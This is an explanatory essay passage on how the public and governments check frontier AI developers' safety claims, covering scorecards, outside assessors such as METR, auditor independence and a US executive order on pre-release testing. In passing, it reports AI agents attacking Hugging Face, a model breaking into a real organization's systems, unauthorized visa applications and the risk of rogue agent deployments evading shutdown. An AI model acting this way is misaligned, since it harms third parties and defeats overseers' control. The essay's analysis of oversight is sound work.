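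A company that scores zero for securing its model weights may still have excellent security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. Another company can earn points by publishing a description of its security that nobody has checked. The study therefore measures how far the public can confirm that companies kept their promises, not whether they kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

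The AI Safety Index relies more on judgment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to give companies letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, the panel graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got a D or D−. No company did better than a D on "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems more capable than people.

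A panel can tell a thoughtful safety plan from an empty one, which a checklist of disclosures cannot do. But a different panel might give different grades, and both panels would depend partly on what companies tell them. For the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published OpenAI's answers to its questionnaire. OpenAI wrote that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its models, and that outside testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates. The panel could give credit for this testing but could not see how hard the testers had tried.

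*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only how much developers disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may be because the index added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A high score is weak evidence of safety, because a company that published detailed evidence that its model was dangerous would also score well.

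Each of the three scorecards has a different company at or near the top: OpenAI for kept promises, Anthropic for safety and IBM for transparency. A company that quotes its best result is being selective, as with the favorable tests described in the last section, so it helps to check what the score measured.

### Late reports and a withdrawn promise

Outsiders can tell from public documents whether a developer released a safety report with its model. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without one. The company explained that the release was "experimental", according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). Google published a short report about three weeks after the launch. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, and told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and did not need one. xAI released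 Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

Google and OpenAI had both promised the White House a report with every significant new release. Their explanations depend on which releases count as significant, and the commitments are open to interpretation on that point. Staged release makes them more so, because a company can call a model experimental while millions of people use it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

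When a company reports its test results late, people who must decide in the first weeks whether to rely on the model have to do so without them. The testing itself may have been on time, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company finished it early enough to affect the release.

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 was more serious, although the company made it openly. Since 2023, Anthropic had promised in its safety framework to pause work on more capable models if the required safeguards were not ready. In the third version, it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to Time magazine's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company still promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

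Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that the science of evaluation had proved too uncertain to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. It replaced the promise with a commitment to publish regular Risk Reports, some of which would be reviewed by outsiders.

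The argument has some force. A pause by one company does not stop the others, and a promise the company expects to break under pressure means little. But the new condition is much harder for outsiders to check. They could check the old rule by comparing a model's capabilities with its safeguards, whereas now they would also have to know which company Anthropic's leaders believe is ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told Time that the change was understandable but worried that danger could now grow gradually, with no single moment that raises alarm.

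Events later in the year also weaken the claim that a company gains nothing by slowing down alone. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that after the July incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Neither waited for a binding agreement with its competitors. But these slowdowns were short and followed accidents. A long pause because of a test result would set a company back far more.

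On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers object that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself while warning against such AI. The organizers also cite the dropped commitment. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

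The number of signatures is evidence of lost trust, but not of how well Anthropic's safeguards perform, and people with opposite aims can sign the same criticism. Anthropic can also answer part of the charge of inconsistency, because in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for frontier companies to slow down together, which fits the company's view that a pause works only if others join. But that does not address the objection that Anthropic keeps building in the meantime.

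### Tests under contract

Scorecards cannot show what a model does, so developers also let outsiders test it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company does this because the tests validate safety claims, protect against blind spots and make risks more visible to the public. Some outside testers work for governments. Most of the rest work for nonprofits and small companies that sign an agreement with the developer.

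In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose score depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about its risks. In return, METR (2026) signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it. METR published both of its estimates, so OpenAI evidently approved an awkward result. But when a company must approve a report about itself, readers cannot tell what, if anything, was removed.

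External tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development. Developers use new models internally long before release, and the danger at that stage depends as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. A tester who receives only the model cannot assess that monitoring. Apollo was preparing to offer embedded assessments when it wrote this, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the chronology of the July incidents supports the argument.

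### Reviews of a written risk case

A risk case is a written argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A reviewer examines the argument instead of repeating every test. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, for example, divides its case on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) into eight numbered claims. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. An outsider can then identify which claims the argument depends on and which are weak.

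METR has reviewed these reports since 2025. Anthropic gave METR full and redacted versions of its report, along with internal documents, written answers and interviews, for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, to give an outside judgment on whether the removals were reasonable (METR, 2026).

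These reviews have sometimes disagreed with the company. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support this claim, because it relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees. That is a small sample, and employees may be biased because they work on the models and their company wants to release them. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. METR (2026) published its original review together with one that anticipated the changes, so readers could see how the criticism had affected the report.

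The October 2026 review covered misalignment. Anthropic had just raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or to training that had made the models trustworthy. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples in the confidential version of the report, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

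It matters why the risk is low, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: the model can cause one, it would try to, and safeguards fail to stop it. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the risk.

| | Able to | Would try | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three good barriers | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| One very good barrier | 0.4% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
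| Three good barriers, after a more capable model arrives | 100% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| One very good barrier, after a more capable model arrives | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Both companies start with the same risk, but the one that had relied on its model's lack of capability ends up with 25 times as much. Because models are gaining capabilities quickly, METR's agreement that the July models posed little risk is weak evidence about later models.

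The review was light, since Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal report and did not test the models for it. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to appear, but a right of veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it.

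### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the month from February 16. It covered the AI agents the companies used internally, which a test before public release would miss. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw reasoning, and much unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and an exercise, initiated by an Anthropic employee, in which a member of METR's red team worked inside a company.

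METR assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, a group of agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they would succeed given the company's safeguards). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one that would survive serious efforts to shut it down, but METR expected this to change considerably within months.

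The report came out in May, and two months later the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack fits METR's forecast well, though it doesn't prove that the whole analysis was right. OpenAI had still not extended its monitoring to those evaluations, which shows the limits of a published warning.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, but METR made only minor changes. METR was unusually frank about the concessions it did make:

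- Any company could leave the pilot silently before it had approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when the findings looked bad.
- Companies could remove or anonymize their own information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

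METR says its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and the omissions probably did not change them. But because the report describes all four companies together, customers and lawmakers cannot learn from it which one monitors its agents best, and a company with poor monitoring feels less pressure to improve.

### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside assessors continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team on October 15. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

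The next table compares the terms, using EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo has published the most detailed terms of the four.

| | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI and four assessors, November |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR employees, with company equipment and desks | Six from Apollo, for four months; numbers for the others vary |
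| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data, code, monitoring records and staff, according to the task |
| Subject | Risk assessments in general | A set task for each assessor |
| Redactions | Anthropic may require them in categories fixed beforehand, and decides what belongs in each | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, though in Apollo's case not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
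| Veto | None | None over reports as a whole, but OpenAI may ask for a delay |

METR's arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in access. At OpenAI, METR looks for misbehavior in the company's biggest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it will not find the most serious problem if that problem is in another run. At Anthropic, METR can follow a lead from one team to the next. Anthropic's other assessors get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

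OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also includes an unusual condition that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing gossip or misquoting OpenAI. But employees' accounts may be the only evidence that, for example, managers ignored a warning. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers can learn something from the refusal.

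Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI says it fulfills a different and weaker pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with outside evaluators, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. Goodfire's role is the furthest from an independent check. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve training, so Mowshowitz compares the role to contract work, though it may still make models safer.

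The first large report to come out of the new access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described some removals only in general terms because a clearer description would have revealed what was removed.

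The light October review was published in full, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic had no veto over the much deeper November assessment, yet most of its best evidence was missing from the published version. This makes sense because an assessor who sees how a company trains its models has many more secrets to reveal than one who sees only a written report, so rights to publish matter more as access grows.

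METR's deeper access revealed something the public could not otherwise have learned. In August Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Both wordings are accurate, but Anthropic's sounds more reassuring.

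In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had by mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider without the confidential figures could hardly have reached that view.

Preparing for an outside check can also uncover problems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its July review had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these transcripts contained a fourth break-in to a real organization's systems, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, three months before the earliest case the company had known about. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter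 to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and found no other incident as serious as these four.

Giving outside assessors access creates a security risk, because each assessor is another place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considers both incidents near misses and has since spent more on security. Developers may therefore have a real reason to hesitate before sharing their most sensitive records with a small nonprofit.

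Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing personal views, argues that assessors cannot yet verify claims about loss of control over AI, because verification requires a precise claim and an agreed way to check it, and research in this area has neither. For example, companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra thinks the field can develop standards only if the evidence is public, because other researchers cannot correct a judgment without seeing what it was based on.

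That makes the November redactions more harmful than they would be in a mature field. When an accountant approves a company's books, readers don't need to see the invoices, because the required checks are well known. METR's researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, so another team might well have read it differently. Anthropic's fear of helping competitors is legitimate, especially since faster progress elsewhere could increase the danger. Anthropic could keep the redacted material private but let a second assessor see the same evidence and publish its own verdict. Readers would learn more from agreement between the two assessors than from either verdict alone.

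### Who pays the assessor

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic.

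METR does lack authority. It can't delay a release or fine anyone, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. It is harder to tell whether METR is too close to Anthropic. Its October review was severe, which one wouldn't expect from a captured assessor. But METR has admitted that it sometimes held back unflattering claims, which shows that relationships do affect its work, if only slightly.

Money creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR has long declined payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free access and computing credits. Larger evaluators will need an income. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years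 in building up this work. Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a second reason not to alarm its customers.

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Many of them had to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years on a randomly chosen half of 473 factories.

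In that half, the experiment assigned each factory an auditor at random, instead of letting the factory choose, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then visited some of the factories unannounced and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings also earned more. The other half kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly only where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors. Pollution from factories under the new system fell by about 0.21 standard deviations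 compared with the other half, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

A short calculation shows how little the old reports had been worth. Of every 100 factories, 59 exceeded the limit but auditors reported only 7. Even if all 7 reports were correct, 52 polluting factories received a clean report, along with the 41 clean ones. The chance that a factory with a clean report was over the limit was therefore

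52 / (52 + 41) ≈ 56%

Without any report, the chance would have been 59%. If the new system removed 80% of those 52 false reports, about 10 would remain, and the chance would drop to 10 / (10 + 41), or about 20%.

The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them, the rechecking and the bonus all at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. An AI company that copied only the central fund might get much less benefit. Rechecking is also the hardest part to copy. Engineers can put a second probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is misaligned, and no law sets a limit on misalignment. Random checks would work better for narrower matters, such as whether a developer ran the test it described on the model version it named.

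Gujarat's regulator could also require audits and close factories, and it had many auditors to choose from. Only a handful of organizations can assess a frontier model, so a fund that assigned them at random would soon send a team with no biology experience to assess a biological risk. No one has found AI assessors filing false reports on a scale close to that found in India. Some assessors work for nonprofits founded out of concern about AI, which gives them a reason to report bad news that a factory's paid auditor did not have.

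Assessors do depend on developers for access, which the experiment never tested. A factory in Gujarat could not turn away an auditor sent by the regulator, but an AI company decides whom it admits. METR takes no fee, yet it still offered companies the option of withdrawing quietly to get them to take part. A central fund would not solve this problem, because an assessor with secure funding can still lose access by publishing a harsh report. The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be a body that pays qualified assessors, assigns them to companies, and can require the companies to admit them. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to propose by mid-December 2026 what governments could do for such assessors, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

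## Pre-release testing at a government's request

Since June 2026 the US government has asked frontier developers to let it test their most capable models before almost anyone else uses them. Developers may formally refuse, but it is unclear what would happen to one that did. A developer can turn away a private assessor without much consequence, but a government also awards contracts and can issue orders.

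### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build the classified hacking benchmark and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) applies that threshold after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

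Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to banks and power companies on April 1. It can ask the government beforehand whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give federal agencies access from March 2, the earliest date the 30-day limit allows. The developer and the government choose together which "trusted partners" will get the model on April 1. The public gets it later, on a date the order doesn't specify.

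The total delay can be much longer than 30 days, because the order doesn't limit how long the NSA may take to decide whether a model is covered or how long the partner stage may last.

The order's clause against mandatory licensing or preclearance limits only the section that contains it. The government keeps its powers under other laws, and it used one of them ten days later.

An earlier draft, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reports would also have been voluntary, asked developers for their models at least 90 days before release. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 but called off the ceremony, saying the draft "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now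 with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory.

The length of the window matters because new versions come out quickly. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November, or about one every eleven weeks. With a 90-day review, the government would often still have been testing one version when the next was ready.

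### The directive to Anthropic

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar Anthropic from giving Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban extended to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of export control powers of this kind. Anthropic had to comply with the order, and it withdrew both models from everyone.

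The government and Anthropic give different accounts of the danger. According to the risk analysts at RANE (2026), the government acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, and the White House worried that China could gain access to the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws.

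Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled every company's models over such narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but UK AISI has found even universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, which supports the argument.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted the power to come from a statute, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The missing details also created a practical problem, because a company can't easily show that it has fixed a fault if it doesn't know exactly what the government objects to. Anthropic worked with the government on stronger safeguards, and the models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

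### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month, since before the directive to Anthropic. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release the model at first only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. On June 24 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

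The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* uses milder words, saying only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) describes a process in which OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. A company hoping to launch within weeks would have found negative feedback hard to ignore.

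An unnamed source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. However, OpenAI rated the most powerful version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below its Critical threshold because, in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also acknowledged that tests cannot cover every use of a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. It planned to use the preview for more red-team testing and to find out whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work.

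OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9. The agencies had not yet finished the framework, so the preview only partly followed the process in the order.

| | Executive Order 14409 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Models affected | Those above a classified threshold | One that officials considered comparable to Mythos |
| Government access before partners | Up to 30 days | Previews for about a month |
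| Choice of partners | Company and government together | OpenAI proposed names and needed government approval |
| Time between partner access and general release | Not specified | 13 days |

### The unpublished framework and the dispute over British testing

The White House met its August deadline but kept the framework private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the text with a wider group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration had no duty to broadcast everything unclassified.

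Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

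On September 24 Politico reported that the National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said the policy applied "because they're American companies", and that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

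It makes some sense for the US government to test first, because a model that finds unknown flaws could find them in US government systems, and wider access makes leaks more likely. But delaying the other government's tests also removes an independent check while its results can still affect the release. Both governments tested Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch, which suggests that the two reviews can overlap.

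On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately replied when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Straits Times.

### When a request is still voluntary

Three questions help to judge whether a request is voluntary: whether the company can refuse, what it would lose by refusing, and whether it knows the criteria.

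OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, since no order required the limited preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But the Commerce Department had just shown that it could stop a model with a letter, and Anthropic's models were still offline when the preview began. If OpenAI had refused, the government could have sent it a similar letter.

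The consequences of refusing are harder to judge because no developer is known to have refused. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, point out that the order contains no penalties, but warn that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that once most of an industry joins a voluntary arrangement, the arrangement tends to become the standard of care, the level of caution expected of a responsible company.

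A shutdown would have been a more immediate cost. OpenAI accepted a delay of 13 days between the preview and general release, while Anthropic lost 19 days of service. Let *p* be the chance that refusing leads to a shutdown of the same length. If a day of shutdown costs as much as a day of delay, the two choices are equally good when

19 × *p* = 13, so *p* ≈ 68%

By this measure, OpenAI should have refused unless it thought a shutdown was likely. But a shutdown after launch also interrupts customers who have come to rely on the model. If it costs three times as much per day, then

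3 × 19 × *p* = 13, so *p* ≈ 23%

A company that saw even a one-in-four chance of an order would then do better to agree. OpenAI also couldn't know in June that Anthropic's shutdown would end after 19 days. It said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability", which is consistent with this reasoning.

The criteria were unknown because neither the classified benchmark nor the framework existed yet. "Mythos-like" compares a model with a competitor's, and OpenAI could not have used it months earlier to predict whether its own model would qualify. Since August the companies have known more about the procedure, but the threshold is still classified. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not know in advance whether its next model will be covered.

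As with developers' own tests, the government has good reason to hide the tasks and perhaps the score, but not the deadlines, the name of the deciding official or the way to contest a decision. Outsiders need this information to see whether the government treats competitors alike. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics fear a system with no published criteria or appeals would let officials decide which companies reach the market. Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, calls it an "informal" licensing regime.

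The preview was therefore legally voluntary, but OpenAI had strong reasons to agree and no clear standard it could use to argue for less. It may still have agreed willingly, since it had reportedly supported even the 90-day draft and wanted some kind of phased release anyway. The best evidence of pressure is that OpenAI accepted terms it hadn't planned for, especially the government's approval of each customer.

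By the same tests, the directive to Anthropic was not voluntary. It is less clear whether the British request was. Anthropic appears to have complied, but nobody has said what would have happened if it had not. The policy also changed within weeks, so a company could hardly have planned around it.

Whether the government calls a practice voluntary is a poor guide to whether companies can refuse it. On October 9 a White House task force declared that reporting security incidents involving their models was an obligation for developers, not a voluntary step. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models had submitted twenty visa applications to the State Department during testing. But the task force named no penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), so on paper a company could ignore the obligation as easily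 as it could decline the request about GPT-5.6.

Voluntary promises can also gain deadlines. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. They have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

### Whether early access should become the default

OpenAI took part in the process but wrote that government approval of this kind should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. Of these groups, defenders matter most for security. A hospital outside the group of about 20 companies could not use GPT-5.6 to look for security flaws in its network during those 13 days, though attackers could not use the model either.

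The case for early access is that the government can use the time to repair its own systems and help others repair theirs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that, before the public has a model, agencies could detect ways of abusing it. The NSA may also know attack methods it cannot share with a company, so it could run tests that no developer can. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. If they do, early access would help some of the defenders OpenAI is concerned about.

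How much the government can achieve in 30 days depends on how fast people fix the flaws it finds. Judging by the repairs that followed Glasswing and the PHP leak, a month is long enough to fix many flaws but not the hardest ones. The delay also helps less if another developer, perhaps abroad, releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

The Congressional Research Service identifies further weaknesses. A developer may decline to take part, the threshold may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Agencies would also hold sensitive details about many companies' models, which would make the agencies an attractive target for spies. Because the review comes just before release, it can miss harm that happens during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

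Another problem is that the NSA also spies on other countries and could use the flaws a model finds to do so. Under the order, the government's access should come with conditions on use. The framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether those conditions prevent such use.

### Independent assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, accepts the order's aims but criticizes its design. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. For example, if a faulty task made the benchmark overrate a model, the office that approved the task would also rule on the model.

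Its first proposal is to use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and staff who work on cybersecurity for the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable.

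This would largely solve the problem of developers paying their own assessors. It would do less to make the assessors independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them and already has contracts with them. A center might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark is wrong. But a second technical opinion would still be better than none, especially if the center had to record its disagreements in writing.

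The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. For example, any company might qualify if it runs a regional power grid and has staff who can install patches within a week. With published criteria, a company that was left out could see why and argue its case, and officials would find it harder to favor particular businesses. The criteria would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer, so there is little security reason to keep them secret.

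Civilian testers could provide a further check, but their independence is also in doubt. The main US testing center is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly called CAISI. In November the Associated Press reported that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

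An informal reporting line brings the testers closer to officials who have other interests in the outcome, though it does not show that anyone has changed a test result. Those officials could use a harsh result to justify restricting a company they distrust, or a mild one to clear the way for a launch they want. Outsiders might not notice if a result were skewed, because the government's earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. The center could ease this concern by publishing its methods and conclusions, with dangerous details removed, and by letting an outside body repeat some of its tests.

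## How law protects, rewards or replaces voluntary practice

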